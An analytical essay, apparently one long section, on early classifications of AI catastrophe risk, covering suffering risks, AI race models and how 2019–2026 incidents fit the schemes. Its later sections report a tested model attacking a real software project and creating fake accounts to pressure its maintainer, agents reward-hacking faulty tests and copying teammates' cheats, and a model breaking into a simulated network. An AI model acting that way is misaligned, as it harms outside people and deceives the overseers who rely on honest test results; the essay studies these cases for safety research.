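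These workers might also have few pleasures to compensate. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific actions, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A superintelligence that gave its workers everything they needed for their tasks would have little reason to give them positive emotions. This argument is quite speculative because it applies a theory of human emotions to machines that might work very differently.

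Even an AI with a benevolent goal might use workers that can suffer. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If the AI's goal was to maximise happiness and it took this estimate literally, it might not wait for someone to design workers that cannot suffer.

Another way is mind crime. The last is "flawed realization", in which an AI's values are mostly right but contain a flaw that ruins the result. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from them might value propriety over preventing pain.

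Sotala and Gloor also argue that a superintelligence could prevent almost any s-risk if it became a singleton. Without one, competition might produce a world that nobody wants. For example, if digital workers were more productive when anxious, employers who kept their workers happy would lose business to those who didn't, and might have to abandon the practice to survive. A singleton could prevent this by imposing the same rules on everyone.

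The singleton would have to supervise people as well as markets. If it gave each person a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what happened there, some people would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. The argument also depends on the singleton having good values, because nobody could stop one with bad values.

Sotala and Gloor recommend work on alignment, since most people would not want their AI to cause such suffering. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that this work could also produce "near misses", AIs whose values are almost right. An AI designed only to make paperclips would have no reason to create beings like us, but one designed to fill the universe with happy minds might misunderstand happiness and create minds with severe depression. Near misses would be very rare with no alignment research and would never happen with perfect research. They are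 most likely somewhere in between, so further research could raise or lower the risk. Tomasik does not conclude that near misses are worse overall than AIs that ignore human values, because those AIs would have no moral objection to torture.

He also calculates what might happen if designers told an AI to minimise suffering and an error reversed the sign of its goal. Let *M* be the most suffering that the reachable universe could contain, and suppose it would contain a millionth of that by default. The AI could then prevent at most 10⁻⁶ × *M*, while the error would create *M*. If the error has a probability *p*, the expected harm exceeds the greatest possible benefit when

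*p* × *M* > 10⁻⁶ × *M*

or when *p* is more than one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the default figure is only an illustration. It does show why a goal that sounds compassionate may be risky.

Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler fallback goal, which it would adopt if its main goal failed a safety check. They warn that the fallback goal should not be to reduce suffering, because rival AIs could then create suffering to coerce the AI.

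### Are they likely enough to matter?

Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as probable as extinction, and Daniel considers them not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, but neither source gives a figure. Tomasik gives a personal estimate of about 70 percent for a different claim, that human colonisation of space would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate leaves out any happiness that colonisation would create.

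Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each scenario is improbable, there are so many that one may well occur. As with Sotala's list of routes to catastrophe, this argument holds only if the scenarios do not all depend on the same condition, and most of those involving AI require digital minds that can suffer. Daniel replies that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for such minds in principle. But that leaves open whether the programs useful to an AI could suffer, and Sotala and Gloor call the requirements for consciousness a major question mark.

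Another objection is that hardly anyone wants such a future. The writer Ben West argued that people are "not evil, just lazy" and keep animals in factory farms because it is cheap. He thought they would stop if growing meat from cells were cheaper. Daniel agrees that evil intent is unlikely, but thinks accidents and conflicts are much more plausible causes. West's argument is reassuring only if the cheapest method is painless, and he accepted that a desire for efficiency could also lead to suffering.

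Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future, gave a different reason for optimism. Suppose some future civilisations use resources to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others use resources to produce suffering. If pleasure takes no more energy to produce than suffering, even a slight preference for kindness would make pleasure more common. Sotala and Gloor agree that this makes net suffering less likely, but point out that astronomical suffering could still occur alongside the pleasure.

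Some people compare worrying about s-risks to Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that one should obey God however unlikely it is that God exists. Daniel answers that the case for s-risks rests on scientific theories and knowledge of the world, not on one arbitrarily chosen religious text. This is a fair reply to the charge that the same argument would work for any imagined hell, but it does not show that s-risks are probable enough to act on.

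Baumann is more cautious, calling the examples informed guesses that might together make up only a small fraction of all s-risks. If so, refuting every example would not rule out other s-risks, but it is also hard to see what evidence would count against them. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) takes a more practical approach and looks for conditions that would make many s-risks more likely or worse. Poor governance, for instance, may not cause a disaster but can prevent people from responding well to one. People can study and improve governance without knowing which scenario to expect.

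### Does suffering need special moral weight?

Almost every moral view gives some reason to prevent s-risks, since almost everyone thinks suffering is bad. Whether to put them ahead of extinction depends partly on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Let *H* be the amount of happiness expected in the future, *S* the amount of suffering, and *E* the units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. The future is worth having, on balance, if

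*H* − *E* × *S* > 0

or if *H*/*S* is greater than *E*. Suppose the future contains a thousand times as much happiness as suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally, so that *E* is 1, should welcome it. Someone for whom *E* is 10,000 should not, and might object to preventing extinction without also improving the future. Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, in which case no ratio is high enough.

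Althaus and Gloor thought the ratio of expected future happiness to expected future suffering was probably above one, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. Some prominent effective altruists had suggested a ratio of a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor considered much too high. They also noted that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but extremely good futures, so a typical future may be considerably worse than the average.

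A person can prioritize s-risks without giving suffering special weight. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would still want to avoid pan-generational net suffering, and might find s-risks easier to prevent or more neglected than extinction. Daniel warns that priority also depends on an outcome's probability and the chance of making a difference, so being the worst possible outcome is not enough.

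Even people who care only about suffering can disagree about colonising space, because aliens might colonise it if humans do not. In an example from Tomasik, aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and people with humane values only 0.5. But there is a 50 percent chance that humane values lose control of the process, in which case it also causes 1 unit. The expected suffering from human colonisation is then

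0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

so it is better than staying at home only if the chance of aliens arriving is above 75 percent. Tomasik doubted that it was so high, but remained uncertain whether colonisation would be good or bad.

He still did not want to fight supporters of colonisation, because he thought they would probably win and that people worried about suffering would achieve more by accepting colonisation in return for safeguards. *Mini map of s-risks* similarly opposes any attempt to prevent s-risks by making extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that s-risks belong in the discussion but warns that excessive scepticism could prevent people from flourishing in space. But Knutsson (2025) notes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one of these risks may increase another.

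### What the 2018 catalogue missed

Leaving out s-risks let Turchin and Denkenberger compare disasters of roughly the same kind. But s-risks reappear in their discussion of AI that someone programs to be evil, such as a hacker's AI built to torture people, which covers only part of the agential type. Incidental suffering, which Daniel thought more plausible, has no entry of its own. An AI that left humanity alone but filled other planets with suffering workers would appear in the catalogue only as one that ignores people.

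The exclusion also hides conflicts between remedies. Turchin and Denkenberger treat an AI that stops working as a catastrophe, because people may depend on it. Daniel uses an AI that shuts down after 1,000 years as a simple example of a safeguard, because the shutdown would end any suffering the AI was causing. Someone designing an automatic shutdown would need to consider both effects, but the catalogue includes only the harm to people who depend on the AI.

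Their account of blackmail is incomplete for the same reason. They describe an indifferent AI that threatens to kill people unless a friendly AI gives in. The indifferent AI could also threaten to create new minds and torture them, and that threat would work even if everyone on Earth were safe or already dead.

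## How did early writers treat races between AI developers?

Developers racing to build AI first might skip safety work to save time. The early classifications covered this danger only briefly. Turchin and Denkenberger included a column for interactions among many agents, Sotala listed competition as one motive for releasing an AI, and Yampolskiy mentioned races only in passing. The detailed work appeared in separate papers, written by some of the same people.

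### Work on arms races

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed a dispute about regulation. Some people wanted governments to slow AI to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between countries would make any attempt fail, and pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) examined why an arms race might lead states to pursue AI research they knew to be dangerous.

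The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* drew on Shulman's work and predicted that governments would eventually take over leading AI projects. According to the paper, a private project might avoid this by staying hidden, but hiding would get harder as surveillance improved. So far the race has mostly been between companies, which advertise their progress.

### The race model

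In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the worry into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
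- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1. When *µ* is large, skill affects a team's score more than skipping precautions does, because dropping every precaution adds only 1.

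Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

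*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*

which gives *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*e* × (*n* − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team only has to move fast enough to keep the second team from overtaking it. With a lead of *Δ*, it can choose a safety level of *Δ*/*e*. The second team could still win by choosing a safety level just below *Δ*/*e* − *Δ*, but its expected payoff would be no higher than if it let the leader win.

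For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, with *µ* at 1.5 and enmity at 1. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75. The stronger team wins and has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose 0.6 and 0.45, and the risk rises to 40 percent. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses only 0.3, the size of its lead, and the risk is 70 percent.

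With capabilities of 1.4 and 0.2, public knowledge lowers the risk instead. The leader is so far ahead that it can take every precaution, and the risk falls to zero. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would not know it was safe to slow down and would run a 30 percent risk.

The table applies the paper's formulas to average the risk over all possible capabilities, with *µ* still at 1.5.

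| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but can reduce it when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

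Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In the first row, a team that knew nothing would choose a safety level of 0.75. After learning its own capability, the most capable team possible would still choose 0.75, and every other team would choose less. Whether the race is more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity, as the first two rows show.

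Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. They suggested keeping capabilities secret in some races, but conceded that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

In the model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their version, a team that leads by a score of *d* wins with probability

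1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 2, but more than 99 percent if *m* is 50. They found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They also considered complete ignorance unrealistic, because states usually have some idea of what they can do. The case for secrecy is therefore weak unless small leads nearly always decide the race.

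The teams also choose their safety only once, so none can respond to what another does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they hold back to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

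Sharing technology has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In the 2013 model, if two teams are publicly known to be equal, the leader's margin and safety are both zero. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that publish every finding immediately. These laboratories are also equal, but none can get ahead by working faster because the others receive its discoveries at once. They therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

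It also matters who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model assumes a disaster affects every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer who ignored safety. Similarly, in the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe companies advance 1.5 steps a round and safe ones advance 1, but an unsafe company may lose everything it has earned. Placing the loss on the unsafe company is a reasonable way to model a faulty product, but a poor way to model an escaped superintelligence, which could harm everyone.

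A shared disaster may also fail to deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the catastrophe would hit both competitors, so it doesn't affect either one's decision about whether to move first. The risk does affect teams' choices in the 2013 model, because a team can reduce it by being more careful.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are more concerned about a rival winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In other cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to, or the leader pauses but the weaker state sees a chance to overtake it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly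 finds that when the rivalry is moderate, a weaker state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology.

Roussel and colleagues present it as an advance that their model allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing. The 2013 model can express much the same thing through low enmity, because *e* is really a ratio:

*e* = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

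If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −9, then *e* is 0.1. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities would then take every precaution as long as *µ* was at least 0.2. A reckless race is therefore not inevitable in the older model. Teams skip precautions when they think losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, or when caution would reduce their chance of winning too much.

The model assumes that caution always slows development. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion with Armstrong, a reader argued that developers might need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Both changes could lower the risk, but companies would anyway take precautions that make a product work better, and the model is about precautions that don't.

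### Competition that nobody wins

The race ends when somebody builds the first AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also asked what would happen if no project won outright. In this multipolar outcome, companies could copy digital workers cheaply, and wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy, which might be too little for a person to live on. Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s, after tractors and cars replaced them. People who owned capital, however, might do very well, at least for a time.

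If digital workers that felt nothing were more productive than those that enjoyed life, competition might lead the unfeeling ones to take over. Bostrom imagined that this could leave an enormously wealthy economy with nobody to benefit from it.

Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) reached a similar conclusion by starting with an ordinary firm. The firm makes batteries for electric cars, and its inventor, workers, managers and shareholders all have human reasons for taking part. Alexander imagined replacing them one at a time with machines and algorithms. Eventually even the customers could be other automated companies, such as a mine that sells iron to a steelmaker that builds robots for the mine, and the economy would keep growing without serving anyone.

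Nobody in this story makes a technical mistake or wants to do harm, so it fits what later writers called structural risk. But the story depends on governments letting companies with no human owners hold property and use up resources that people need. A state could refuse, though it might worry about falling behind states that didn't.

AIs might also race one another. In *Self-improvement races*, Oesterheld (2016) compared AIs that hurry to improve themselves with countries in an arms race. An AI that rushes to redesign itself may change in ways it did not intend, and Oesterheld thought AIs would need to find ways to cooperate to avoid this.

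### When talk of a race makes one

Bostrom observed that a project's fear of being overtaken is enough to start a race, even if no rival exists. The Manhattan Project is a partial example. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, applied this concern to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of a real race, such as neglected safety and a greater chance of war, from the dangers of talking about one. Politicians who describe AI as a race to be won may frighten other countries into racing and make it harder to argue for caution at home. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and governments to describe AI development as a shared effort.

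In the 2013 model, talk of a race raises enmity (*e*). For two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's abilities, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 25 percent, even though the technology and the teams' abilities stay the same. But avoiding such talk would not help much once the competition was real, and by 2018 companies were already competing for researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

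The argument continued in 2025, when *Against racing to AGI* maintained that racing is against a country's own interests, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race too. In October 2025, signatories of an open statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Roussel and colleagues report that, shortly afterwards, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars in investment. Critics of the statement cited this as proof that a country that stopped alone would fall behind.

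### Slowing down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, asked for a slower race. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace with government support, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of rival American companies soon voiced support.

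Six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much from going faster.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

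The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the training delay would have a median effect of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to study waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. During a waiting period, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

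| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

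The estimates come from the same group or use its model, so they are not independent, and they measure delays to different milestones. But they differ enough to show that only the cap comes close to the year or two Amodei wanted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

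Anthropic's behaviour fits the 2013 model fairly well. In the model, the leader uses its lead for safety, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race. A company a few months ahead can slow down by six weeks and stay ahead, but not by a year or two. Karpf concluded instead that the leading company should not decide how the industry is policed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is more hopeful about competition than the model. It describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers, so rivals copy them. Amodei's evidence is that other companies became interested in a practice after a few recruits said they had chosen Anthropic because of it. If he is right, some precautions improve a company's chance of winning. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz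 objects that a company trying to lead on safety by staying at the front also pushes others to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

Gan's model compares restraint by one laboratory with a rule for all of them. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory followed the rule, the others would slow only partway to that pace, and most of the benefit would disappear. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan took the 75 percent from an AI Futures Project scenario and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed.

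A common rule also needs a way to check who is following it. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which posted the news of Anthropic's delay, asked whether the company had just finished training some models and would have moved on to the next stage anyway. Outside evaluators could settle that, and Larsen and Dean want auditors to verify how each company divides its computing power. Such checks needn't reveal how capable a company's unreleased models are. In the 2013 model, that information can make a close race more dangerous.

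## How well do the early classifications fit later events?

AI companies ended up racing one another, as several early writers had feared. But one correct forecast is weak evidence that the early classifications as a whole fit later events, because anyone who looks for a match can find one. A fairer test is to take a fixed set of later cases and try to place each of them in every scheme.

The table shows where five later cases would fit in the early classifications. It does not show whether anyone foresaw them, since a writer can describe a danger without categorizing it, or create a category that covers a case they never imagined. The table does not account for severity, because four of the cases did little or no damage, while Sotala was writing about catastrophes, as were Turchin and Denkenberger.

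| Case | Yampolskiy's matrix | Sotala's table | Turchin and Denkenberger's grid | Three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sign error trains a language model towards bad output (2019) | Cell c | No place | Present systems; human error or bugs | Accident |
| A model under test attacks a real software project (July 2026) | Cell c or d | Cyberwarfare and social manipulation, but no matching way of becoming autonomous | Misinterpreted goal; stage unclear | Accident |
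| Cheating spreads among AI agents (November 2026) | Cell h by its examples, but not by its definition | Several AIs, but nothing else | Many agents; stage unclear | Accident, perhaps partly structural |
| A model breaks into a simulated company network (December 2026) | No place until someone misuses the ability | Cyberwarfare, but the AI is still cooperating | Narrow AI by ability; column depends on the user | No place until someone misuses the ability |
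| People gradually lose influence (a later argument) | No place | A gradual shift in power, but the AIs may never stop cooperating | Many agents; stage unclear | Structural |

A case has one clear place in only 4 of the 20 entries, three for the three-way split and one for the matrix. It has no place in another 4 and fits partly in the remaining 12. The split does best partly because it has so few categories. A category picked at random would be right one time in three with the split, one in eight with the matrix and one in 80 with the grid.

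### The flipped sign

In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text with a positive tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to be as negative as possible.

A reversed reward usually produces nonsense. Let *r* be the score for a text, *K* a measure of how far the model has drifted from natural language, and *β* the weight of the penalty for drifting. Training should maximise

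*r* − *β* × *K*

Reversing the sign of *r* − *β* × *K* gives −*r* + *β* × *K*, which would reward the model for drifting into gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty separately, so the penalty's two reversals cancelled out. This left −*r* − *β* × *K*, and the model wrote fluent text that was "maximally bad".

Yampolskiy had described a flipped sign four years earlier, in his example of an AI that maximises cancer. His example involved hackers tampering with a finished system, whereas here programmers made a mistake during training. He also listed plain bugs in cell c, so the case clearly fits there. His matrix classifies it best, because it records the stage as well as the mistake. The three-way split records only that it was an accident, and in Turchin and Denkenberger's grid it could go under either the programmers' error or the resulting bug. Sotala's table doesn't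 cover a model that gained no power.

This is the closest match between an early example and a later event, but Yampolskiy deserves only modest credit for it. Programmers often get signs wrong, so it was fairly safe to predict that one would do so in an AI system. He did not foresee that a second error would make the result worse by keeping the text readable.

### The attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI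 (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Early writers had described AIs that used such methods. Sotala listed hacking and social manipulation among the abilities that could make an AI dangerous. Yampolskiy expected that an AI might pursue a harmless goal in harmful ways. He warned that even a "Tool AI", built only to answer questions in one field, might try to obtain more computing resources by any means.

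The model's reasoning was less familiar. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, so unlike an AI planning a treacherous turn, it apparently believed it was still in a test when it attacked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. They also found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief cannot fully explain its behaviour. They found similar results in other companies' models.

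Someone worried only about a treacherous turn would distrust a model's good behaviour in a test but might dismiss its bad behaviour if the model had treated the situation as unreal. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count this bad behaviour as important evidence anyway.

The case could go in cell c of the matrix if training gave the model bad goals, or in cell d if the model misread the limits of its instructions. Cell h is for self-improving AI, and nothing suggests that Mythos 5 had rewritten itself.

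The three-way split classifies the case best. Neither Anthropic nor AISI intended the attack, so it was an accident, and AISI responded by taking more care. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI says it has improved its isolation and monitoring of models. The label "accident" is still awkward because it describes only what the people involved intended, and creating fake accounts is deliberate deception.

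### Cheating among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

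An AI reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats it checked, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, so rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect.

Yampolskiy came close to this in cell h, where he wrote that groups of AIs might become dangerous even if each of them was safe. But he was describing superhuman AIs that improve themselves, while Vaid's agents ran released models that stayed the same during the experiment as the information they shared changed. Even one sentence in the instructions could make a difference. When told that code passing the visible tests was accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with no example to copy. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

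Turchin and Denkenberger's column for many agents fits this case best, because it draws attention to how the agents affect one another. The match is loose, though, because their main example was an arms race between rivals, and Vaid's agents were teammates. The case might also count as structural, since acceptance gave the agents an incentive to cheat, but only if AI agents count as actors in the same way as companies and states.

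Vaid's results support blaming both the individual model, which would mean retraining it, and the interaction, which would mean changing what the agents show one another. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two warnings. The model also mattered, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

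The experiments do not show how often such cheating starts in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. In networks of 256 agents, 30 percent were cheating on the first problem after three rounds of spread, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

### The simulated network

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a test on an imitation company network called Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). No security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

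The AI did what its testers asked and harmed nobody, so two of the schemes cannot classify the case. If a criminal used the same ability, that would be misuse and go in cell b of the matrix. If a model used it against someone without being told to, as Mythos 5 tried to do, that would be an accident.

Sotala's table fits this case best because it lists cyberwarfare as a source of power regardless of who controls it. The fit is still only partial, because the table describes AIs that have stopped cooperating with people, and this model had not stopped. The test also cannot show how much strategic advantage the ability would bring, because nobody was defending the network.

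Turchin and Denkenberger had warned about AI that finds software flaws, and Yampolskiy had listed cyber weapons that could break into networks and disrupt infrastructure. He also repeated his earlier warning that an artificially intelligent virus would be "unquestionably disastrous". These warnings correctly anticipated the ability, but they mostly concern programs built as weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model that can also help a company repair its network.

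### Losing influence gradually

The last case is an argument about the future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* argues that many smaller disruptions might weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust, until a modest shock caused a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers harms that worsen one another.

Bales's scenario leaves out most of the standard story. It has no decisive strategic advantage that lets a single actor dominate the world, no hard takeoff too fast for people to respond to, and no superintelligence that pursues a goal such as making paperclips without limit.

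Let *h₁*, *h₂*, …, *hₙ* be the damage that each harm would do alone, and *H* the damage they do together. Bales's claim is that *H* could be much greater than

*h₁* + *h₂* + … + *hₙ*

A cyberattack that closed hospitals would do more damage if disinformation had already led people to ignore official advice. A classification that lists each harm separately will miss the extra damage from their interaction.

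Several early writers had described part of this. Sotala included a gradual shift in power in his table, his survey with Yampolskiy described employers automating more and more decisions, and Turchin and Denkenberger compared humans to an endangered species. They wrote mainly about work and the economy, and only loosely foresaw the route through surveillance, disinformation and lost trust.

The argument fits most clearly in the structural category, because people could lose influence through many separate decisions without any one culprit. But the whole scenario does not fit in one category. Bales uses the split to sort the individual harms, putting cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons under misuse, flawed systems under accidents, and lower wages under systemic harms.

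He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to explore. The case is therefore evidence that early writers anticipated a later concern, but it cannot show that the concern was justified.

### How impressive are the matches?

A long list will match almost anything to some degree. Suppose a classification contains 40 scenarios, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of loosely resembling any given event. The chance that at least one does is

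1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. Turchin and Denkenberger listed several dozen scenarios, so a loose match with their grid is weak evidence of foresight.

The choice of cases also favours the early writers. Most of the cases come from AI safety research, a field that several of these writers helped to establish, and its researchers still look for the kinds of failure that interested those writers. Five cases from a newspaper's coverage of AI would probably include a biased algorithm and a false story, and these schemes have no separate category for either.

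Forecasts that have not come true also count as misses, which applies to three of the matrix's eight cells. Nobody has received an AI in an alien signal (cell e), and there seems to be no clear case of a cosmic ray making an AI hostile (cell f) or of a seed AI developing its own goals and escaping its rules (cell g). Turchin and Denkenberger's later stages cannot be scored yet, because the absence of a superintelligence so far does not show what one would do.

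A stricter test is whether someone who had read the early work would have taken the right precaution. The early work does well on the July 2026 attack, because Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey had discussed confining AIs, and a model without internet access could not have reached a real software project. It does less well on the flipped sign, because a reader who took Yampolskiy's cancer example literally would have guarded against hackers, which would not have stopped a programmer's mistake. It does worst on the cheating agents, because a reader warned that groups of safe AIs may be dangerous would not have known from that to check the contents of the agents' shared record.

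### What the early schemes left out

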